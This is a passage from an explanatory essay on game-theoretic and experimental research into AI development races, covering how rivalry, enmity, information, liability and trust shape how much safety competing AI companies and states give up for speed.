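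His pessimism did make him work less hard, though it did not make him less scrupulous. He wrote that he had pushed himself hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he was now taking some time off, as one would expect if effort makes little difference when failure is nearly certain. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, calls dying with dignity a demotivating and depressing idea. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead, a term from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game.

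The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in its 2024 strategy update that its researchers had concluded in December 2020 that the research effort they began in 2017 had largely failed. In the same update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It did not respond to the failure by building AI faster. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had no product to release and no investors to satisfy, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a company with the same beliefs would behave. But it does show that near-certainty of doom can lead people to try to stop AI development.

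## The "Racing to the Precipice" model and its successors

Unlike MIRI, an AI company has rivals, and time it spends on safety may let one of them get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this pressure. It lets each developer choose how careful to be, whereas the simple games for developers A and B offered only two choices. The model yields a formula for how careful the leader of a race can be without losing the lead.

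### Capability minus safety

In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

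A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, as in the coordination game for A and B. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that real companies might have a lower *e* because coming first may bring only a modest advantage and a disaster could wreck an economy they all depend on.

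Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with safety just below *s* − *D*. It gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average if it accepts defeat and almost *s* − *D* if it cuts corners to win. Cutting corners is better when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader then has to reduce its safety to get back in front, the runner-up cuts again, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to *D*/*e*, where the runner-up has nothing to gain from further cuts. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can maintain complete safety.

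With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.6) or lowers its safety enough to overtake (0.5 − 0.2).

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. A leader's good intentions therefore don't allow it to be more cautious and still win. If it refuses to lower its safety in response to its rival, it loses, and everyone is exposed to the risk from the rival's lower safety. This is a problem for founders who thought AI would be safer in their hands, because a company can be careful and still win only if it has a comfortable lead or a rival that doesn't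 much mind losing.

### More teams and more information

The model has three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
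| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. As *μ* approaches zero, teams take no precautions. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

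Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so a larger field leaves the leader with less room for safety. In the first row of the table, a third team would raise the risk from 42% to 53%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

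Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information could increase the danger. In the first row, two teams that know nothing choose complete safety. If one of them lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by only half a point, and its AI is less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Once teams know each other's capabilities, those that are close together know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If teams know only their own capability, a weak team lowers its safety in the hope that its rivals are weak too, but this matters only if it wins. A bad outcome therefore requires every team to be weak, which is rare when *μ* is large. With public information, a bad outcome requires only that the top two teams be close.

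The ranking can change when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last row, where public knowledge is safer than private. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that luck matters too. In the original model, the team with the best score always wins. In the 2023 model, a state with a lower score sometimes wins, and the authors vary how decisive a small lead is. If two states' scores differ by 0.2, the leader's chance of winning might be 55% in a race that depends mostly on luck and 98% in a very decisive one.

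Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. In other races, both sides compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, and this benefit outweighs the harm of discovering that the contest is close. They mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Secrecy is therefore a poor general remedy for racing. It could help two closely matched developers in a winner-take-all contest, but it could also keep a developer racing against a rival that is far behind.

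### Why companies race for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide resources such as money and computing power between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and more dangerously.

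They also find that a company can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value for each company, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that five equally matched companies pursue a prize worth 100, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and a catastrophe would set each company back 60. A company that races expects to gain 10 from the prize (a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe times a 20% chance of winning) and lose 30 from catastrophe, for a total of −20. If it drops out and the other four continue at the same risk, it expects −30. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but each does better by staying in. A chief executive in this position could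 sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions to win, which is how Bueno de Mesquita interprets some companies' calls for rules.

The critical number of companies also determines whether limiting computing power would help. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom only when there are more companies than the critical number. With fewer companies, extra resources can reduce the risk because each company also has more to devote to safety. The researchers therefore see merit in having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain. A public project that put safety first might also make private companies more cautious.

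The fixed pool of resources isolates the effect of competition but leaves out the extra money a new company brings to the race.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. His model covers a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies have equal computing power, which doubles every six months. Each devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

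A catastrophe at any of the companies would destroy the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, and one year of research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Delay therefore makes each step safer, though it also lengthens exposure to state risk.

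Gan measures the benefit of one more month of delay in this model as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, no company falls behind the others, and the only loss comes from receiving the rewards a month later. He sets this loss at 0.25%, so the companies accept the delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

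A company that waits alone also reduces its chance of winning the prize, a further loss of 2.5% that brings its total loss to 2.75%. It removes only its own third of the danger, because its rivals carry on as before. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by the whole industry would be worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

| What the companies take into account | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
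|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize and only their own third of the hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard their own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for speed, and only their own third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that reduction due to the prize for speed depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the prize first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If he first makes each company count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaging the two orders gives 65% for the prize and 35% for the shared hazard. The order matters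 because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

The common rule in this model nearly halts capability research, giving it less than a thousandth of the companies' computing power. Takeoff still ends within six years only because that power keeps doubling, and after 69 months it would be about 2,900 times its starting level. If chip supply or electricity ran short, takeoff would take far longer under the same rule. The rule maximizes the companies' joint value without counting anyone else's losses, so it doesn't show what pace would be best for humanity.

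### One company's restraint

If one company adopts the share set by the common rule and its two rivals are free to respond, the rivals cut their own shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. By Gan's formulas, the restrained company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred.

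This is a strong argument for binding everyone, but it doesn't support the belief that one company's choice makes no difference. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an extraordinary achievement for a single company, even if it lost its lead. The model supports the narrower complaint that a company acting alone bears nearly the whole burden of restraint while its rivals share the benefit.

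It is less certain whether rivals slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can lead its competitors to go slowly by credibly committing to do so itself. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with what each company keeps if it loses, and by speeding up if the prize is smaller. His main example lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small act of restraint does not change rivals' speed.

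More spending on safety reduces risk less than one might expect, because safer companies race harder. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing companies increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under a common rule. An agreement that covers safety audits but does not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, therefore does not slow the race in this model.

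Complete openness does slow development. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would move everyone closer to danger together. Companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, two equally capable teams that know they are level end up with no safety at all, because they can still break the tie by cutting precautions, whereas companies that share all their findings have no private lead to win. Real openness would fall well short of this, since companies publish late, keep some findings secret and have foreign rivals who can read whatever they release.

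### Where Gan's result breaks down

The 18 months in the headline comparison is an assumption. Gan took it, the 75% risk and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the competition for the prize to produce that share. He describes the numbers as illustrative. The model works out what would follow if companies raced like this, without testing whether they do.

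How much the prize and the shared hazard each explain depends on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize explains an average of 44% of the difference, so the shared hazard matters more. If the risk from racing is below about 11.8%, the assumed speed can be explained without a prize, because companies that count only a third of the danger would already put more than half of their computing power into capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Many researchers would therefore expect companies to race, but for a different reason from the one he emphasises.

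The model also fails to reproduce the assumed race if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The danger in each month is then so concentrated that getting through it quickly itself has a safety benefit. If Gan keeps competition for the prize as strong as before, companies race at the 95% maximum when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months. This is a serious limitation because the median takeoff forecasts he cites run from 9 to 18 months.

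The model's results depend on safety research making progress during the delay. If waiting produced no useful knowledge, each extra month would only add state risk, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Because the model assumes that delay makes AI safer, it gives no independent support to that claim.

### Safety that helps a company compete

In all three models, resources spent on safety give a company no commercial advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety and product quality are hard to separate in practice. Fierce competition should therefore encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. But research on rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and the paper argues that frontier developers neglect it.

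The formula for the leader's safety can include this effect. If better sales make up for half the speed a team loses to precautions, the runner-up has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and if sales make up for four-fifths of the lost speed, it can maintain complete safety.

Liability has a similar effect. If a team that causes a disaster must pay damages worth half the prize, the same lead supports a safety level of about 0.53. But damages deter a company only if courts and claimants would survive the accident, so liability, too, works better against ordinary accidents than against extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition need not reduce safety, and concludes that researchers have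 to establish the effect of competition on safety separately in each setting.

Companies can also benefit from releasing second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experiments, and may wait too long. They are more likely to rush when they use similar technology. Reputation could also make companies more careful, since one that causes a small accident today may lose the customers it needs for its next product. Neither learning from rivals nor concern for reputation helps if the first serious failure causes extinction.

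The models also have companies choose their level of effort only once. Real companies release one system after another and can watch their rivals in between. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that when teams choose only once, as in Armstrong et al.'s model, no team can see a rival stop and then decide to stop too.

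## Whether a greater shared danger makes rivals slow down

Rivals who would all die in the same disaster have a common interest in avoiding it. Some game theorists find that this interest grows with the danger, while others find that a larger danger makes no difference or even adds to the pressure to race. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer expects its rival to do.

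In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, present one of the simplest models. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some precautions. One will build AGI and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, *x*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

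Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains 20 and loses *c*. If *c* is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is above 20, it is a coordination game, in which both may keep to the baseline or both may accelerate. The general threshold for *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so a smaller prize for winning has the same effect as a larger danger.

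If the rival accelerates, however, a country does better by 20 if it accelerates too, whether *c* is 1 or 1 million, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. A country therefore keeps to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least 20/*c*. This threshold falls as the danger grows, from 67% when *c* is 30 to 20% when *c* is 100.

In a version with many rounds, the countries earn ordinary profits from AI until AGI arrives, so restraint is easier if AGI seems far away. With a *c* of 10, accelerating alone improves a country's expected result from AGI by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, ordinary profits have to be about 1.1 higher per round at the baseline pace to offset this. If the chance is 50%, they have to be 10 higher. Forecasts that AGI is close therefore make cooperation harder, even when they don't change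 anyone's view of the danger.

### How the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers what happens late in a race, when two developers could each launch AGI. Launching costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. If it is unsafe, both developers lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

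Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Launching first is better than following whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe and is worth 100 if it is, launching it costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. If each developer loses 200 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect −60 and the follower −100. If each loses 2,000, they can expect −960 and −1,000. Leading is better than following by 40 in both cases, although both developers would prefer that nobody launched.

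Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which a developer launches to avoid coming second, even though it expects a loss. In the example, being first beats being second once the AI is worth more than 20, but a launch has a positive expected payoff only above 220. If the cost of catastrophe rises from 200 to 2,000, the upper limit rises to 2,020 and the lower one stays at 20. The region grows because launches that would have happened anyway now have a negative expected payoff, not because developers are more eager to launch.

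A greater shared danger does make rivals more eager to launch first if each believes that its own AI is safer. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%. The advantage of launching first then rises from 60 to 240 when the harm from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 2,000. This is the replaceability argument that AI founders used, expressed as a formula, and both developers can believe it at once. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up, because it would make each developer more afraid of the other's mistakes.

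In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from striking first survives as long as its enemy also refrains, and the threat of retaliation gives the enemy a reason to do so. The harm from nuclear war therefore counts only against the decision to attack. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than 220.

### Liability and a shared prize

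A penalty that only the launching developer pays does not cancel out. A developer that owed *D* for a failed launch would no longer launch when it expected to lose. Tan recommends a penalty of 2*D* because the launch also endangers the rival. Developers otherwise ignore that harm, as Gan also finds. In the example, a liability of 400 raises the value at which a developer launches from 20 to 420.

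Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still deter some launches.

Sharing the prize gives rivals less reason to fear coming second. The follower would need about 48% of the value to raise the threshold to 420, and an equal split would remove the incentive to launch first. But Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing because the winner could dominate its rival economically and militarily. A rival who believes that has little reason to trust the winner's promise to share unless a third party can enforce it.

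### A rival who is certain to launch

Tan's two payoffs leave out the possibility that neither developer launches, because Tan assumes that if one holds back, the other launches at that moment with the same risk. Suppose instead that a developer who holds back thinks its rival will launch with probability *z*, and that both get 0 if nobody launches. In the example, holding back is worth −100*z* and launching is worth −60, so restraint is better if *z* is below 60%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, that threshold rises to 96%. The greater danger again makes restraint more attractive, unless a developer is almost certain that its rival will launch.

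Tan acknowledges this difference from the RAND model. He argues that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. That may accurately describe the last weeks before a launch, but it means that his result depends on certainty about the rival and does not follow from the shared danger alone.

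In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose either to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and take every precaution. A state that pauses may still win if it has a large enough lead, and its AI would then be safe. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even when the other state races, which is impossible in Tan's model. If losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each state does better to pause, whatever the other does.

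At intermediate costs, the result depends on the gap between the states. They may need to trust each other, as in the RAND model's coordination game, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. The states are most likely to race when they are evenly matched. They are more likely to pause if they doubt superintelligence can be built or if the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But rising fear doesn't show that the cost is high enough for a pause in their model.

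Other researchers disagree similarly about whether rival states would cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence also count against it. They reason that if the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could provoke a war between great powers, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other. Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a game and reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other when they play the game only once.

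### Changing speed while safety catches up

Real developers can slow down, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this at any moment. Each chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, which works like the safety range in Carlsmith's model, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, both companies begin to face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

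Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means that companies level at the threshold advance together as fast as safety improves. If one company is ahead, the other may hurry to catch up while the leader slows down or stops.

This example uses the paper's numbers, taking each of its time units as ten years. Safety advances at half of full speed. Developing at full speed raises a company's profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they pace. They discount future profits at 30% a year. A stream of profits is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate) years of current profit, so pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years.

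Racing also exposes the companies to a yearly risk of disaster, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If that risk is 9%, racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years of profit. Pacing is better for both companies whenever the yearly risk exceeds the 5 percentage points of growth they give up by pacing.

| Yearly risk while racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
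|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 years of profit | 4 | Only racing |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4 | Only pacing |

At a risk of 9%, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and its rival, which always races, is a year behind. If the leader slows to the safe pace, the rival catches up in two years, and then both race. The leader gets two safe years but loses its advantage, and it ends up with 3.40 years of profit, compared with 3.45 if it races from the start.

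At 12%, the same slowdown is worth 3.22 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 3.13, so the leader slows down even though its rival never will. It does so only above 10%, because slowing to half speed gives up half of the 20% growth that its own development brings. Danger slows this company but not Tan's developers, because as long as the company leads, its own speed determines whether anyone is in danger.

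The result depends on how far development has already gone. In this model, a system above the safety threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the companies are too far past the threshold, they lose more by waiting than they gain, so they keep racing. An agreement to slow down is easier to reach before they get that far.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do. If safety research depends on the newest models, pacing would also slow safety improvements, and the companies would gain less from pacing. But the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

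### Hidden progress

The threat of a race can hold these companies to an agreed speed, since each knows that the other will start racing if it sees its rival go faster. Secrecy weakens this threat. If the companies see each other's systems only at public release, one can race in private and build up a lead before its rival responds.

In the example above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about six years between internal development and release if racing carries a constant 9% yearly risk, but only about ten and a half months if the risk is 6%. Real delays are usually months, so hidden progress matters most when the danger is only slightly greater than the growth the companies would give up. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR has done, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems. Better information doesn't guarantee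 pacing, however, because racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model at every length of delay.

### Trust that a rival will stop

A company also has to believe that its rival would respond sensibly to what it sees. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can't restart development once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from developing more powerful systems and ends when both companies stop. If the companies see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they stop when another step would add more risk than profit, and a greater danger makes them stop sooner.

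The researchers then add a chance that a rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, and a random delay before each company notices that the other has stopped. A rational company can stop at an agreed time or continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for proof protects it from a rival that never stops. It also lets the company gain a small lead over a rival that does stop, but it creates more danger in the meantime.

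The table applies their formulas to a company that thinks its rival has only an 8% chance of being rational. The race carries a 63% chance of disaster in a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Values are in years of current profit.

| Average delay before a company notices a stop | Stop at the agreed time | Wait for proof | Stop first, without an agreement | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
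| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When monitoring has a four-year delay, a company does better by stopping at the agreed time than by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so an agreement between rational companies can hold. They may also race forever, because neither wants to stop first. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. But if both companies wait, neither stops, so the agreement fails and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

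With a six-month delay, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing forever, because a rational rival will notice soon enough and stop too. Transparency now helps, but only a little at this level of trust. The formula only caps the probability that two rational companies will race forever at 90%. If each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50%, the cap drops below 1%. Inspections would therefore help far more between companies that already have some trust in each other.

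So little trust can support an agreement in this example only because the yearly chance of disaster is so high, at 63%. With the four-year delay, each company needs to believe there is at least about a 7% chance that its rival is rational. If the yearly chance of disaster were 45%, the required level would be about 34%. As in the RAND model, companies need less trust when the danger is greater. But if trust is below the required level, two perfectly rational companies race until disaster strikes, because each fears that the other will never stop.

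If danger remains after everyone has stopped, a higher risk can make a company less willing to stop. Suppose another year of development would raise profit by 10% and permanently add two percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. At a discount rate of 10%, a company should stop if the existing risk is 5% a year, but continue if it is 20%. At the higher risk, the company expects less future profit, so it loses less by adding to the danger. This resembles the impatience that fear of extinction can cause, and it is a strong reason to stop while the existing risk is still low.

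### Pessimism about rivals

Pessimism about AI therefore tends to make developers hold back, while pessimism about rivals tends to make them race. In most of these models, a developer that thinks AI is more dangerous needs less trust in its rivals to hold back. If it thinks they will never hold back, the danger must be much greater before it will, and in the RAND model no danger is great enough. Developers that expect their rivals to race can also bring about that race.

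Suppose the harm from catastrophe in the RAND example is 100. Each country would keep to the baseline if it thought there was at least a 20% chance that its rival would do the same, but each puts the chance at 10%. Both accelerate, and each takes the other's acceleration as proof that it was right. Neither finds out that its rival would have accepted a slower pace. The race is therefore poor evidence that cooperation was impossible, because countries willing to cooperate can still race when they distrust each other.

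This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly. A country that can show it is going slowly gives its rival a reason to revise a pessimistic estimate. Their model assumes that both countries see the same danger, which they list as a limitation. If one country rates the harm from a catastrophe at 10 and the other at 100, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the more worried country understands this, it accelerates too. Its pessimism about its rival is then correct, and proving its own restraint won't help. It has to convince the other country of the danger or make winning less valuable.

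## Experiments on people racing under risk

Real people may not reason like the players in any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to compete in a simplified technology race. Players took more risks after their rival did, but they did not take fewer risks when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%.

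### A race for two pounds

Each player took the role of a company with one competitor. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round than safe development, whatever the competitor did.

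At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race could not suffer a setback.

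The table shows how many units a player could expect, on average, if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10% risk, unsafe development is the better choice whether or not the rival develops safely. At 60% and 90% risk, the race is a coordination game. If these were the only two strategies, a player at 60% risk should stay safe only when the rival is at least 68% likely to do so. At 90% risk, a 3% likelihood is enough.

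Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes some unsafe play worthwhile even at the 90% risk level. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many dropped out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would choose safe moves more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe moves.

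Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both risk levels. A winner who chose it that often had about a one-in-three chance of a setback at the 60% risk level and a one-in-two chance at the 90% level. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

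The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafe moves 64% of the time, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The lower risk may not explain this difference, because the groups played at different times and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

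They then used a regression to look for other patterns, predicting each choice from what had happened so far in the race. The table gives the main results from the fullest version of the regression, including how each situation changes the odds of an unsafe move. The last column shows how each situation would change a player's chance of choosing the unsafe move if it were otherwise 50%.

| Situation | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value | 50% becomes |
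|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 | 65% |
| Player is one step ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player's first move in the race was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.24 | about 0.06 | 55% |

The figure for the rival's last move applies to players who had just played safe themselves and were about level in the race. The figure for being ahead applies when both players had just played safe. By the same coefficient, being one step behind multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by 1.34, so a 50% chance becomes 57%.

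The result for the rival's behaviour is the better supported of the two main findings, since that behaviour was a significant predictor in every version of this regression that included it. The association was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, where an unsafe move by the rival was associated with 1.33 times the odds and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal. Each player's moves influence the other's from the first round, so a rival's unsafe move may partly be a response to the player's own earlier moves.

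The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Position was significant in only one of the four versions that included it. In the fullest version, the effect also reverses for players whose own last move was unsafe. Being a step ahead raises these players' odds of another unsafe move by about a fifth. People chose unsafe moves 58% of the time overall, so both players can have just played safe in only a minority of rounds.

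### Why losing was safe

The rules may explain part of the link between falling behind and taking risks. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units for each unsafe move without risking one. Players who chose unsafe moves when they were behind may have been responding sensibly to the rules rather than acting out of fear of defeat.

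In Fernández Domingos and Han's model of the same game, when the maximum risk is 90%, a player does better by staying half a step behind a rival who always plays unsafe than by winning. The loser keeps a few units, while the winner will probably lose everything. Unlike a player in the game, a developer can't protect itself from extinction by losing the race.

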